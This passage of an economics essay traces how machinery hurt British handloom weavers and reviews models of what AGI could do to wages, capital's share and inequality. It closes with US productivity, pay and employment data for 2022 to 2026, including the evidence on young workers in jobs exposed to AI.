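Machine-breaking carried much heavier penalties. Burning down a mill was already a capital crime, and in 1812 Parliament extended the death penalty to breaking the frames used to knit stockings. That April a crowd burned a power-loom mill at Westhoughton, near Bolton, and the authorities hanged four people for it. In April 1826, with food prices high and perhaps half or more of the weavers short of work, crowds in east Lancashire spent four days destroying power looms. The Open University account describes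 this as a plea for help after strikes and petitions had failed. Lord Liverpool's government had refused to pay relief, arguing that employers would respond by cutting wages further.

Fewer than one in ten British men could vote before 1832, and Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own. Weavers' complaints about pay therefore turned into demands for the vote. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to call for parliamentary reform, and cavalry attacked the crowd in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

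### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the most influential economist of the day, entered Parliament in 1819 and told the Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He thought that workers who lost their jobs to a machine would find others, because the capital that had employed them still existed and its owner would want to use it. Two years later he withdrew that opinion in a new chapter of his main book, *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, and gave an example of how machinery could reduce the demand for labour.

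A capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 is in food and other necessities that he pays to his workers as wages. Each year they produce £15,000 of new necessities. He consumes £2,000 as profit and has £13,000 left for next year's wages. One year he sets half the workers to building a machine. They produce a machine worth £7,500, and the other half produce £7,500 of necessities. He is as rich as before, but after he has taken his £2,000, only £5,500 remains to pay wages, so he has to dismiss more than half his workforce. From then on, the machine and the smaller workforce need to produce only enough to replace the £5,500 and give him the same £2,000. He has no reason to avoid the change, because his income stays the same.

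Ricardo concluded that workers had some reason to fear machinery, but he did not want to discourage its use. In practice, he wrote, inventions spread gradually, and owners mostly pay for them out of new savings rather than the wage fund. Cheaper goods would also help owners save more and eventually hire again. If Britain rejected machines, capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. The economist Nassau Senior accepted Ricardo's example in 1830 but treated it as a rare exception. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, he held that machinery could lower general wages only if building it took labour away from making goods that workers consumed, or if the machine itself used up such goods, as a horse does when it eats grain.

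Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed Ricardo's mind. He had rejected a similar argument in 1817, and from 1819 he sat on a committee about poor relief. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Ricardo's example also fits the weavers poorly, because their pay had collapsed before much capital went into power looms. His argument fits AGI better in one respect, because in an 1821 letter he also considered the extreme case of machinery that could do all the work people did, and wrote that "there would be no demand for labor".

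### Two conditions for sharing the gains

Acemoglu and Johnson give a more general version of the MIT Stone Center's two conditions in their book *Power and Progress* (2023) and apply it to the weavers in the 2024 paper. In their version, technology has to raise what an extra worker adds to output, and workers need enough power to claim a share.

The first condition concerns marginal productivity, which can fall while average productivity rises. Suppose ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and a mill then makes 100 pieces with two people minding machines. Output per worker rises from 10 pieces to 50, but a third person in the mill would have almost nothing to do, so the owner won't pay to attract one. New tasks, such as maintaining the machines or designing new ones, would give the owner a reason to hire. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, such tasks became common only with the railways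 and heavy industry, mostly after 1850.

Their second condition is about power, and British workers acquired it slowly:

| Year | Change in the law |
|---|---|
| 1824–25 | Parliament repealed the Combination Acts, then narrowed what unions could do beyond bargaining over pay and hours |
| 1832 | About one man in five could vote in England and Wales |
| 1833 | First factory inspectors |
| 1847 | Ten-hour day for women and teenagers in textile mills |
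| 1867 | Many working men in towns gained the vote |
| 1871–75 | Unions gained secure legal status and the right to picket peacefully |
| 1884 | About six men in ten could vote |
| 1918 | Nearly all men over 21 and most women over 30 could vote |

Workers' political power can't have started the steady rise in real wages, which began in the 1830s or 1840s, a generation before most working men could vote or rely on the law to protect a union. It may have helped wages grow faster after 1860, and the factory laws directly shortened working hours. The weavers' trade was glutted and would have lost income under almost any law, though Irwin and colleagues attribute the losses to the weavers' lack of bargaining power.

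A review in City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, makes a broader objection. It argues that workers compete with each other, so a person's pay is held down by others willing to do the job for less. This describes weaving before 1820 very well but is less convincing about the mills, where owners had agreed not to compete for each other's workers. An economic historian's review of *Power and Progress* on the website of the Cato Institute, another free-market institute, accuses Acemoglu and Johnson of using history uncritically and neglecting the enormous long-run gains, which eventually reached the poor too. Those gains are real, but a weaver who was 30 in 1806 would have been over 50 by the time average wages were clearly rising, and handloom pay never recovered.

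### What Parliament lived on

The weavers' ruin barely reduced public revenue. In the 1820s about seven-tenths of that revenue came from customs and excise, the duties on goods such as tea, sugar, tobacco, beer and soap. Most of the rest came from stamp duties on legal documents, the land tax and taxes on signs of wealth such as windows and carriages. Parliament had levied an income tax during the wars with France, from 1799 to 1816 with a short break. It did not bring the tax back until 1842, and then only for incomes above £150 a year, more than nine times the average handloom weaver's earnings in 1830.

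Weavers still paid tax on what they bought. On Wood's figures, their combined pay fell from about £9.6 million a year in 1806 to £3.9 million in 1830. If they would have paid a fifth of that lost income in duties, the treasury lost about £1.1 million a year, or 2 per cent of its revenue of around £55 million. The true loss was probably smaller, because people who saved money on cheap cloth spent some of it on other taxed goods. A government that taxes wages directly would lose a larger share of its revenue if pay fell this far across many trades.

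The tax system also gives some reason to doubt that governments listen to the people who fund them. For decades, taxes on workers' beer, tea and tobacco raised a large part of the revenue while Parliament rejected their petitions. When working men gained the vote, in 1867 and 1884, hardly any of them earned enough to pay income tax.

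## Wages in model economies where machines can do all work

Ricardo thought that machinery able to do all human work would leave no demand for labour. Economists who model that case today mostly find that people could still get work, but their pay would depend on the cost of having a machine do the same work. They disagree about whether that pay would be higher or lower than today's.

Economists usually build these models from tasks, which are smaller than jobs. A restaurant has to buy food, cook it, carry it to the table and wash up, and a shortage at any stage limits how many meals it can sell. If a machine takes over the washing-up, it displaces the dishwasher. But the restaurant can now serve more customers with its remaining staff, and may want more waiters. Economists call this added demand for workers the productivity effect. Investment in more machines also makes the people who do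 the remaining tasks scarcer relative to machines.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, only people can do the tasks above it, and that level rises over time. They also assume that the basic tasks never change. In their view, a new job such as prompt engineering only recombines old mental operations like reading, judging and deciding whether to try again. New occupations therefore give workers no lasting protection from a machine that can do all of these operations.

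### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Suppose that capital is ten times as plentiful as labour and that one task is a very poor substitute for another. If the stock of machines stays fixed, Korinek and Suh's formula gives these results, with output and wages both starting at 1:

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
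| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages until machines can do about four-fifths of the tasks. Machines are plentiful, so the work that only people can do limits output, and people can concentrate on it. Beyond that point, there are too few human tasks for the number of workers. At 91 per cent, some people have to do the same tasks as machines. An extra worker then adds no more to output than an extra machine, and the two earn the same. Wages fall by 85 per cent from their peak while output grows by a third.

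In this example, wages would look healthy until shortly before they collapsed, so decades of rising pay tell us little about what full automation would do. The collapse comes later if there is more capital. Labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks machines can do reaches

capital ÷ (capital + labour)

which is 50 per cent if the two are equally plentiful and 91 per cent if capital is ten times as plentiful. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment.

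In Korinek and Suh's main set of simulations, capital can grow by 18 per cent a year in the long run. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, wages and output both grow by about 2 per cent a year. If they take over 12 per cent, wages grow by 12 per cent and output by 18 per cent. Above 18 per cent, automation proceeds faster than investment can keep up, and wages collapse even though some tasks always remain for people. No large economy has grown at anything like 18 per cent a year for long, so these thresholds are useful for understanding how the speeds of automation and investment affect wages, but not for predicting when wages would collapse.

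The simulations cover four cases. Their dates for full automation come from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
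| Aggressive AGI | Everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks very soon, but a long tail stays human | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

With Korinek and Suh's starting values, the wage collapses from 1.40 to 0.50, a loss of nearly two-thirds. The 0.50 figure follows from their assumption that a worker and a unit of capital are equally good at automated tasks, so it isn't a forecast. The more important result is that wages then stay flat while output grows by 18 per cent a year.

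Wages could rise again if AI also automated research, because better technology would make people as well as machines more productive. A government could also keep wages growing by holding automation back. In the 20-year scenario, a government that wanted the fastest possible wage growth would start doing this in year 14, but the economy would eventually lose almost all of the output it could have had. Letting the machines work and paying people an income would cost far less.

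### A ceiling set by the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines AGI as knowing how to do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing, including computing that controls robots. He assumes that computing then grows without limit. He calls work a "bottleneck" if growth cannot continue without more of it, which he thinks is likely for energy, food, logistics and science. "Supplementary" work, such as crafts, hospitality or design, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. In his model, machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, because an essential task left to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. People may keep some of the supplementary work.

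An employer who can rent computing will not pay a person more than the computing would cost:

highest hourly wage = computing time needed to do an hour of the job × rental price

If a chip rents for $2 an hour and does a bookkeeper's work as fast as a person, no employer would pay a bookkeeper more than about $2 an hour. If the job needed twenty such chips at once, the wage limit would be $40, and if one chip could do an hour of the bookkeeper's work in six minutes, it would be 20 cents. Electricity, software fees and the cost of checking for errors all raise the limit. Market power raises it too. If one company owned the only good bookkeeping AI and charged $30 an hour for it, a bookkeeper could earn nearly $30.

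The ceiling on wages is also higher when computing is scarce. If 10,000 bookkeepers earned $40 an hour and there were only enough chips to replace 1,000 of them, employers would bid up the rent on chips until replacing a bookkeeper cost nearly $40 an hour. Most bookkeepers would keep their jobs at close to their old pay. In Korinek and Suh's model of this case, wages and the rent on chips are equal at first. As owners add chips, wages fall until machines have replaced everyone in the newly automated tasks. If other tasks still require people, wages then recover as investment continues, while the rent on chips drops to the ordinary return on capital.

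Computing could well be scarce at first. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain, so the computers together matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The comparison is loose because the estimate of the world's computing dates from 2023 and software doesn't need to imitate a whole brain to do accounting. He expects pay to change gradually if computing is the constraint. If computing is plentiful and only a method for automating the work is missing, an interpreter might earn a premium for years and lose it as soon as a machine masters the last part of the job.

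Some buyers may prefer a human worker. If an AI therapist costs $2 an hour and a client would pay $50 more to talk to a person, a human therapist can charge up to $52. Restrepo doubts that such premiums will last, arguing that enough computing could make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the better doctor because it was a machine. His argument is persuasive for medicine but less so for chess tournaments, where people pay to watch humans even though computers play better.

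Korinek and Suh call jobs that society keeps human by choice "nostalgic jobs", with priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. Enough of them would keep labour scarce and wages growing, even when machines could do everything. A few would not be enough, because displaced workers would compete for them. If millions of people retrained as therapists, fees would fall well below $52. Society might also change its choice, for instance if AI judges proved much fairer than human ones.

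### Why labour's share can vanish without a pay cut

Suppose all the workers in a country can together do as much work as 100 units of computing, and each unit earns $1. If machines provide another 100 units, workers receive half of national income. With 900 units of machine computing they receive 10 per cent, and with 9,900 units 1 per cent. Their total pay is $100 in each case. The labour share tends to zero in Restrepo's model because human capacity is fixed while machine capacity keeps growing.

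Wages could even rise in a second version of the model, in which AI also does scientific work and better technology makes both people and machines more productive. If computing grew by 20 per cent a year and technology by 5 per cent, wages would grow by 5 per cent and output by about 25 per cent.

### Comparative advantage guarantees work, not good pay

A common reply to fears of mass unemployment comes from Ricardo's theory of trade. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its capacity is limited, so it should specialise in what it does best and leave the rest to people. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from clients.

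A person can have a comparative advantage over machines and still earn very little. Suppose an AI system that rents for $2 an hour can write 10 reports or 20 translations in that time, while a person can write one report or four translations. The person is worse at both but has a comparative advantage in translation. The AI system's rental rate sets the price of a report at 20 cents and a translation at 10 cents, so the person earns the most by translating, at 40 cents an hour.

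Restrepo adds that comparative advantage does not always lead to complete specialisation. When one trading partner is much larger than the other, the large one makes both goods and sets their relative prices, and in his model the large partner is AI. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin suggest that readers might see the paper as a formal version of the comparative-advantage argument. It can be both a formal version and a criticism of that argument, since Restrepo agrees that people would still be worth paying and disputes only that trade would keep their wages rising with output.

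### The case that average wages rise

Despite the ceiling, Restrepo argues that AGI would not reduce total wages. He imagines 1 per cent of workers moving to a zone without AI and carrying on exactly as before. They would produce as much per person as before, so if wages outside had fallen below that level, moving workers into the zone would raise the country's output. In a competitive economy, those workers would already have moved. Total wages outside must therefore be at least as high as before AGI, though some people could still lose. The argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If people in the zone also needed land or energy, they would have to outbid the AI economy for them.

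Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, reach a similar conclusion about new technology in general. Their reasoning, in its simplest form, starts from what is left for workers once the owners of capital have received their return:

total wages = output − (interest rate + depreciation rate) × capital

Suppose an economy produces 100 with 400 of capital, and interest and depreciation together come to 10 per cent. Capital receives 40 and workers 60. An invention then raises output to 130. If the cost of capital stays at 10 per cent, workers get 90. Adding machines does not reduce this, because each one has to produce enough to cover its own cost. But if the invention increases demand for capital so much that its cost rises to 20 per cent, capital receives 80 and workers only 50. In this example, wages fall below their original 60 whenever the cost of capital exceeds 17.5 per cent.

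Caselli and Manning (2019) prove, for an economy with many goods and many kinds of worker, that the average wage rises if machines and other investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods. Even if these goods do become relatively more expensive, at least one group of workers gains, and all workers gain if they can move freely between occupations. The proofs require competitive markets, a constant interest rate and no important fixed input other than labour. They also compare economies that have finished adjusting, so they don't cover the decades of adjustment. The published version of the paper describes a fall in all workers' wages as "unlikely" rather than impossible.

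Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) traces the main result to a 1965 book by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. Simon also identified the exception, a scarcity of capital that pushes interest rates up sharply. In a comment on the post, the economist Ben Moll writes that he, Restrepo and Łukasz Rachel overturned the result by assuming that the supply of capital does not fully keep up with demand.

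That exception explains how Korinek and Suh can get falling wages from a competitive model. At their starting values, a unit of capital earns about 16 per cent a year before depreciation, and after wages collapse it earns 50 per cent. The benefits of automation go to whoever owns the machines, much as in Allen's account of early industrial Britain. According to *The Labour Market Impact*, a set of slides published by the Bank of England, technology in such a case harms workers because investment is too low. More investment would eventually fix the problem in an economy that still needed workers, but not under full automation, because in Korinek and Suh's model an extra machine then neither lowers the return on capital nor raises the wage.

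Caselli and Manning accept that robots identical to people would be a different case, because labour would no longer be a fixed input. In their model, wages would then fall to zero along with all prices. They call this an economy of total abundance and say that the transition to it would need a separate model. Their reassuring result therefore applies to technologies that stop short of AGI.

Autor and Kausik, whose estimates also assume competitive markets, prove that the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on how much capital there is per hour of work. Automation raises pay when the labour share is above that level and lowers it when the share is below. They estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the American labour share, such as from 60 to 59.4 per cent of output, raises the average wage by 2.4 per cent. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly after 1995, which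 they estimate slowed wage growth slightly.

The 2.4 per cent figure deserves little weight. The formula behind it uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, which depends on the unit of measurement. The logarithm of 200 dollars per hour is about 5.3, but the logarithm of the same amount in thousands of dollars, 0.2, is about −1.6. With the other parameters unchanged, switching to thousands would turn the estimated gain in wages into a loss. American wages did rise while labour's share fell, but this doesn't show that the falling share caused the rise.

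### When land and energy are limited

Korinek and Suh also model an economy in which machines need a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, that earns a tenth of national income. Wages then peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce, although some tasks are never automated. As machines multiply, each has less of the resource to work with, and the return on capital falls to the minimum that savers will accept. The wage falls with it, to 0.14 in the model's units, compared with 0.50 after full automation without the resource limit.

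Neither Korinek and Suh nor Restrepo includes a minimum cost of living, so their models alone do not show that wages could fall below subsistence. People need food and shelter, which use land and energy that machines could use too. If a power company will pay more to cover a field with solar panels than a farmer can earn from growing wheat there, the field will be used for panels and bread will become more expensive. At the $2 ceiling, a person earns $20 for ten hours of work. That is enough to live on if food and shelter cost $15 a day, but not if competition for land raises the cost to $25.

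Simon's 1965 book compared workers with horses. According to Digitopoly, he argued that the number of horses fell soon after demand for them did, but that the number of people need not fall when demand for their work does. If it didn't, the drop in demand would lower wages or raise unemployment instead.

The severity of this danger depends on whether technology can stretch the supply of land and energy. Restrepo thinks it could, and points out that wages and land rents combined would rise even if it couldn't, though that would not help workers who own no land. At present, natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, half the share Korinek and Suh assume. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, see few signs of that share rising soon, but they expect it to approach 100 per cent if robot factories and solar panels eventually fill the world.

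### What people live on besides wages

If AI made everything ten times cheaper, a $2 wage would buy what $20 buys now. But prices would not all fall equally. Software and manufactured goods might cost almost nothing, while a flat near one's family or an hour of another person's attention stayed expensive. The wages in Korinek and Suh's model are already adjusted for prices, so the fall from 1.40 to 0.50 is a real loss of buying power.

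In Korinek and Suh's model, the household's wage collapses but its total income soars, because they assume a single representative household that owns all the capital. In the earlier table, output per worker is 11 when machines can do 91 per cent of tasks. Each worker would receive 11 if everyone owned an equal share of the machines, but a worker who owned none would receive 1, down from 6.8 at the peak.

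Actual ownership is much closer to the second case. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. They compare Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The American figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

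They expect the gap to be even wider because people hold different mixes of assets. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary family home would contribute nothing to an automated economy. The fastest-growing AI companies are often private, which keeps most small investors out. Private firms now hold 19 per cent of American corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000.

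The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so saving by the rich used to lower the return on capital and raise wages. Robots that need no workers would end this effect. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90 per cent of its returns while the other reinvests 50 per cent, then at a 5 per cent return the first is about 1.8 times as rich as the second after thirty years. At 20 per cent, which might be possible in a fast-growing automated economy, it is about eight times as rich.

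The economist Brian Albrecht gives the most detailed reply in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that capital's share may rise a long way, but not that it must therefore reach 100 per cent. The American labour share is already at its lowest since the Second World War, according to *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, but a falling share can still settle well above zero. It can reach zero while people still earn something only if capital grows forever, which requires the return on capital to stay above what savers demand, however much capital there already is. Korinek and Suh's model meets this condition by assumption, since capital earns 50 per cent a year and savers need only 14. If the model includes a fixed resource, the condition fails and labour keeps a positive share. But wages are lower in that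 version, so a positive labour share would be little comfort.

Albrecht also points out that rapid progress makes machines obsolete. Suppose a $100,000 robot does one person's 2,000 hours of work a year. If its owner needs a 5 per cent return and the robot loses 10 per cent of its value each year, the rent must be at least $15,000 a year, or $7.50 an hour. If it loses 40 per cent because next year's model is much better, the minimum rent rises to $45,000, or $22.50 an hour. Obsolescence therefore raises the ceiling on human wages, but perhaps only temporarily, because the robots that replace this year's model are better or cheaper.

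He is less convincing when he argues that perfect substitutes would make labour worthless. In Restrepo's model, machines can replace people perfectly in essential work, but people still earn what it would cost to have machines do that work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that key assumptions in this debate often go unstated. Ben Thompson is more hopeful about content, his own line of work. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he sees a large potential upside but concedes that this might be wishful thinking.

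Transfers could offset much of the fall in wages. In the table's final state, capital earns 10 for every 1 that a worker earns. Taking a tenth of capital's income and sharing it equally would double the income of a worker who owned nothing, and taking 58 per cent would restore that worker's income to the peak wage of 6.8. Trammell and Patel favour a steep and progressive tax on capital, which they think would have to be global because robot factories could move anywhere. Albrecht warns that as long as production still needs people, such a tax would reduce investment and so lower wages. The calculations above leave out this effect because they treat the stock of machines as fixed.

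## The United States since 2022: jobs, pay and the labour share

American workers produced 2.4 per cent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while their hourly pay rose by only 0.7 per cent after inflation. These figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Third Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026) and cover most of the private economy outside farming. In the same release, the labour share was 52.7 per cent of output, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Pay has therefore lagged behind output over the past year, but it is much less clear that AI is the cause.

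| Series | Third quarter of 2026 | Change over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | – | +2.4% |
| Average hourly pay and benefits, after inflation | – | +0.7% |
| Labour share | 52.7% of output | about −0.8 percentage points |
| Median weekly pay of full-time workers, after inflation | $1,232 | −1.9% |
| Corporate earnings | $4.42 trillion, or 13.37% of GDP | +23% |

The labour share fell from about 53.5 to 52.7 per cent, according to a rough estimate that assumes business output grew at the same rate as GDP. GDP grew by 6 per cent in current dollars. Hours worked grew by 0.2 per cent and hourly pay by 4.2 per cent before adjusting for inflation, so employers' total wage bill grew by about 4.4 per cent.

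### What else moves these numbers

When inflation rises unexpectedly, firms can usually raise prices sooner than workers can renegotiate their pay, so the labour share falls for a while even if no machine has replaced anyone. The share also depends on what firms own. Software and chips lose value within a few years, so a firm that relies on them must spend more of its income on replacements than one that relies on buildings.

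Productivity often jumps when demand picks up, because firms sell more with the staff they already have. Early estimates are also unreliable. The bureau first put productivity growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, then raised it to 4.9 per cent a month later. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, well above the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the past year, so the recent gains came from other industries. That would fit a technology used mostly in offices, but it isn't strong evidence that such a technology caused the gains.

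Profits have grown much faster than pay. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and another $206 billion in the third. In EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026), the economist Mark Zandi attributes companies' larger share of output to weaker unions, dominant firms, tariffs, lower corporate taxes and lower interest costs. AI can also raise profits without replacing any workers. A company that sells chips to a data centre counts the revenue at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. During an investment boom, total profits therefore rise before anyone knows whether the buyers will recover what they spent on chips.

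The table uses median pay, the pay of the worker in the middle, because average pay can rise while most people's pay falls, for example if bonuses at the top grow quickly. The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers, First Quarter 2026* (2026), its release for the second quarter and a news summary of the third, *Median Weekly Earnings Reach $1,232 in Third Quarter 2026* (2026). The percentages compare each quarter with the same quarter of 2025.

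| Quarter of 2026 | Median weekly pay | Rise in pay | Rise in prices | Change in real pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,235 | 3.4% | 2.7% | +0.7% |
| Second | $1,251 | 4.6% | 3.9% | +0.7% |
| Third | $1,232 | 1.5% | 3.5% | −1.9% |

A single bad quarter is weak evidence of stagnation. The number of full-time workers rose by 1.3 million between the second and third quarters, and if many of the additional workers took low-paid jobs, the median could fall without anyone's pay being cut. Results also depend on the measure. According to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, real private-sector wages fell by 0.4 per cent in the year to the second quarter, when the median was still rising. *Real Weekly Earnings Down in Q3* (Chinn, 2026) reports the latest fall for workers overall and for those whose education ended at high school. If chatbots were the main cause,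 graduates in office jobs should have suffered more.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns workers in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University used monthly records from ADP, a company that runs the payrolls of millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. They compared people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, with people of the same age in less exposed ones. They also looked at older workers in the exposed occupations.

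Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by 13 per cent relative to the less exposed group after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researchers compared workers within the same firm, so cuts across a whole company would not produce this result. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. Pay hardly changed. According to MindLounge's *Where did the first rung go?* (2026), employers were hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

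The study found a 13 per cent fall in relative employment, which some later papers misreport as a rise in unemployment. Suppose exposed and unexposed occupations each start with 100 young workers. If the exposed group falls to 94 and the unexposed group grows to 108, employment in the exposed group has fallen by 13 per cent relative to the unexposed group, although it has lost only six jobs. The six people who would have held those jobs may be working as nurses or studying for another degree, in which case they don't count as unemployed.

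Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard University studied data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and found that junior positions had been shrinking since 2023 at companies that adopted AI. This supports the Stanford result with a different source, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that adopted it early may also have been the ones that hired too many juniors in 2021.

Other evidence suggests that graduates' problems began before AI. Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland compared the unemployment rates of young college graduates and young people with only a high-school education. According to a summary by All4Ed (2026), an education advocacy group, the gap is at its narrowest since the late 1970s because graduates have been finding jobs more slowly for decades. The Economist also dates American graduates' difficulties to before ChatGPT's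 release in November 2022, and notes that industries exposed to AI, such as law, employ more people than ever.

Higher interest rates might explain why young people's employment in exposed and unexposed occupations diverged after 2022, which a decades-long decline among graduates does not. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Expensive borrowing can make a firm cancel a software project while keeping its sales staff, so comparing workers within the same firm doesn't rule out interest rates as the cause. A change in tax law also made developers more expensive from 2022. Firms had to spread the deduction for software development costs over at least five years, instead of taking it all in the year they paid, until Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in 2025.

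Employers may also be hiring fewer graduates because of AI that does not exist yet. Gad Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, says in BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished* that employers see little reason to train a graduate for a job they expect to automate soon. He also blames the supply of graduates, which is growing faster than the number of jobs that require a degree. If employers' expectations are the cause, entry-level hiring could recover should AI fall short of them.

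### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated how many white-collar jobs the United States would have, for workers of all ages, if their number had kept growing on its 2005 to 2019 path. The Axios journalists Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the country would have about 33.4 million such jobs but has about 31.9 million, a gap of 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 missing jobs are ones that would have been added if the earlier trend had continued.

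Employment can shrink without layoffs when employers don't replace everyone who leaves. If ten people leave an office of 100 in a year and the manager hires only eight replacements, 98 remain and nobody has been laid off. The two people who would otherwise have been hired lose out, but they are hard to find in statistics on unemployment or redundancy.

The estimate depends heavily on the trend line. The shortfall is 4.5 per cent after nearly seven years, so there would be no gap if the true trend had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year after 2019. The retirement of the large generation born after the Second World War could explain part of such a slowdown. But the trend is based on the years from 2005 to 2019, which include a very deep recession as well as good years.

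The researchers mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible causes. Over-hiring is a good explanation for the fall since 2023 but a poor one for the whole gap, because correcting the excess hiring of 2021 and 2022 should return employment to the old trend, not leave it 1.5 million below. Interest rates are a somewhat stronger explanation, but the Federal Reserve cut its main rate by 1.75 percentage points between September 2024 and December 2025, and white-collar employment has still not recovered. Even then, rates remained far above their near-zero level of 2021, so they may still explain some of the gap.

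Offshoring is harder to rule out. If a company moves an accounting job from Ohio to Bangalore, American employment falls as it would if software had taken over the accounts. Remote work made such moves easier at about the time language models arrived. Data on the same companies' foreign staff could help distinguish the two explanations, since offshoring should raise employment abroad while automation should reduce it everywhere.

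Job advertisements give some support to the AI explanation. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. These declines are modest. If entry-level jobs normally made up 20 per cent of postings, a 5 per cent decline would reduce that to 19 per cent.

Slow hiring also weakens the bargaining position of people with jobs. Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when they are likely to have several offers. Advertised pay was growing by only 2.4 per cent a year in June, more slowly than prices, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Advertised pay affects new hires first, so it tends to change direction before the pay of existing staff.

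### The argument that labour's share will hold

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Atkinson's think tank, expects none of this to last. Its paper *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (May 2026) argues that displaced workers will move into new occupations, as they did when industrial machinery and computers were introduced. By its figures, labour's share of American income mostly stayed between 57 and 64 per cent from the 1950s to 2023 and fell by an average of only 0.1 per cent a year.

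It also calculates how far the labour share would have to fall before tax revenue dropped below its starting level of $4.7 trillion. The model assumes that the economy keeps growing at its recent average annual rate, which would raise revenue to $4.9 trillion in the first year if the labour share stayed at 57 per cent. The share would have to fall to about 52 per cent in that year to cancel the increase, and to about 21 per cent by the tenth year.

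The 21 per cent figure depends on GDP growing by about 4.5 per cent a year, which is roughly its growth rate including inflation. A government whose revenue stayed at $4.7 trillion for ten years could buy much less with it. If the economy instead grows by 2 per cent a year after inflation, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 39 per cent in the tenth year. ITIF's method also errs in the other direction, because it assumes that income shifting from workers to company owners yields no tax.

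Even the higher threshold is far away. If the labour share fell by 0.8 points every year, as it seems to have done over the past year, it would lose eight points in a decade, compared with the 18 needed to reduce real revenue. ITIF is therefore right that a collapse in federal revenue is not imminent, at least if the government can accept revenue that grows more slowly than the economy.

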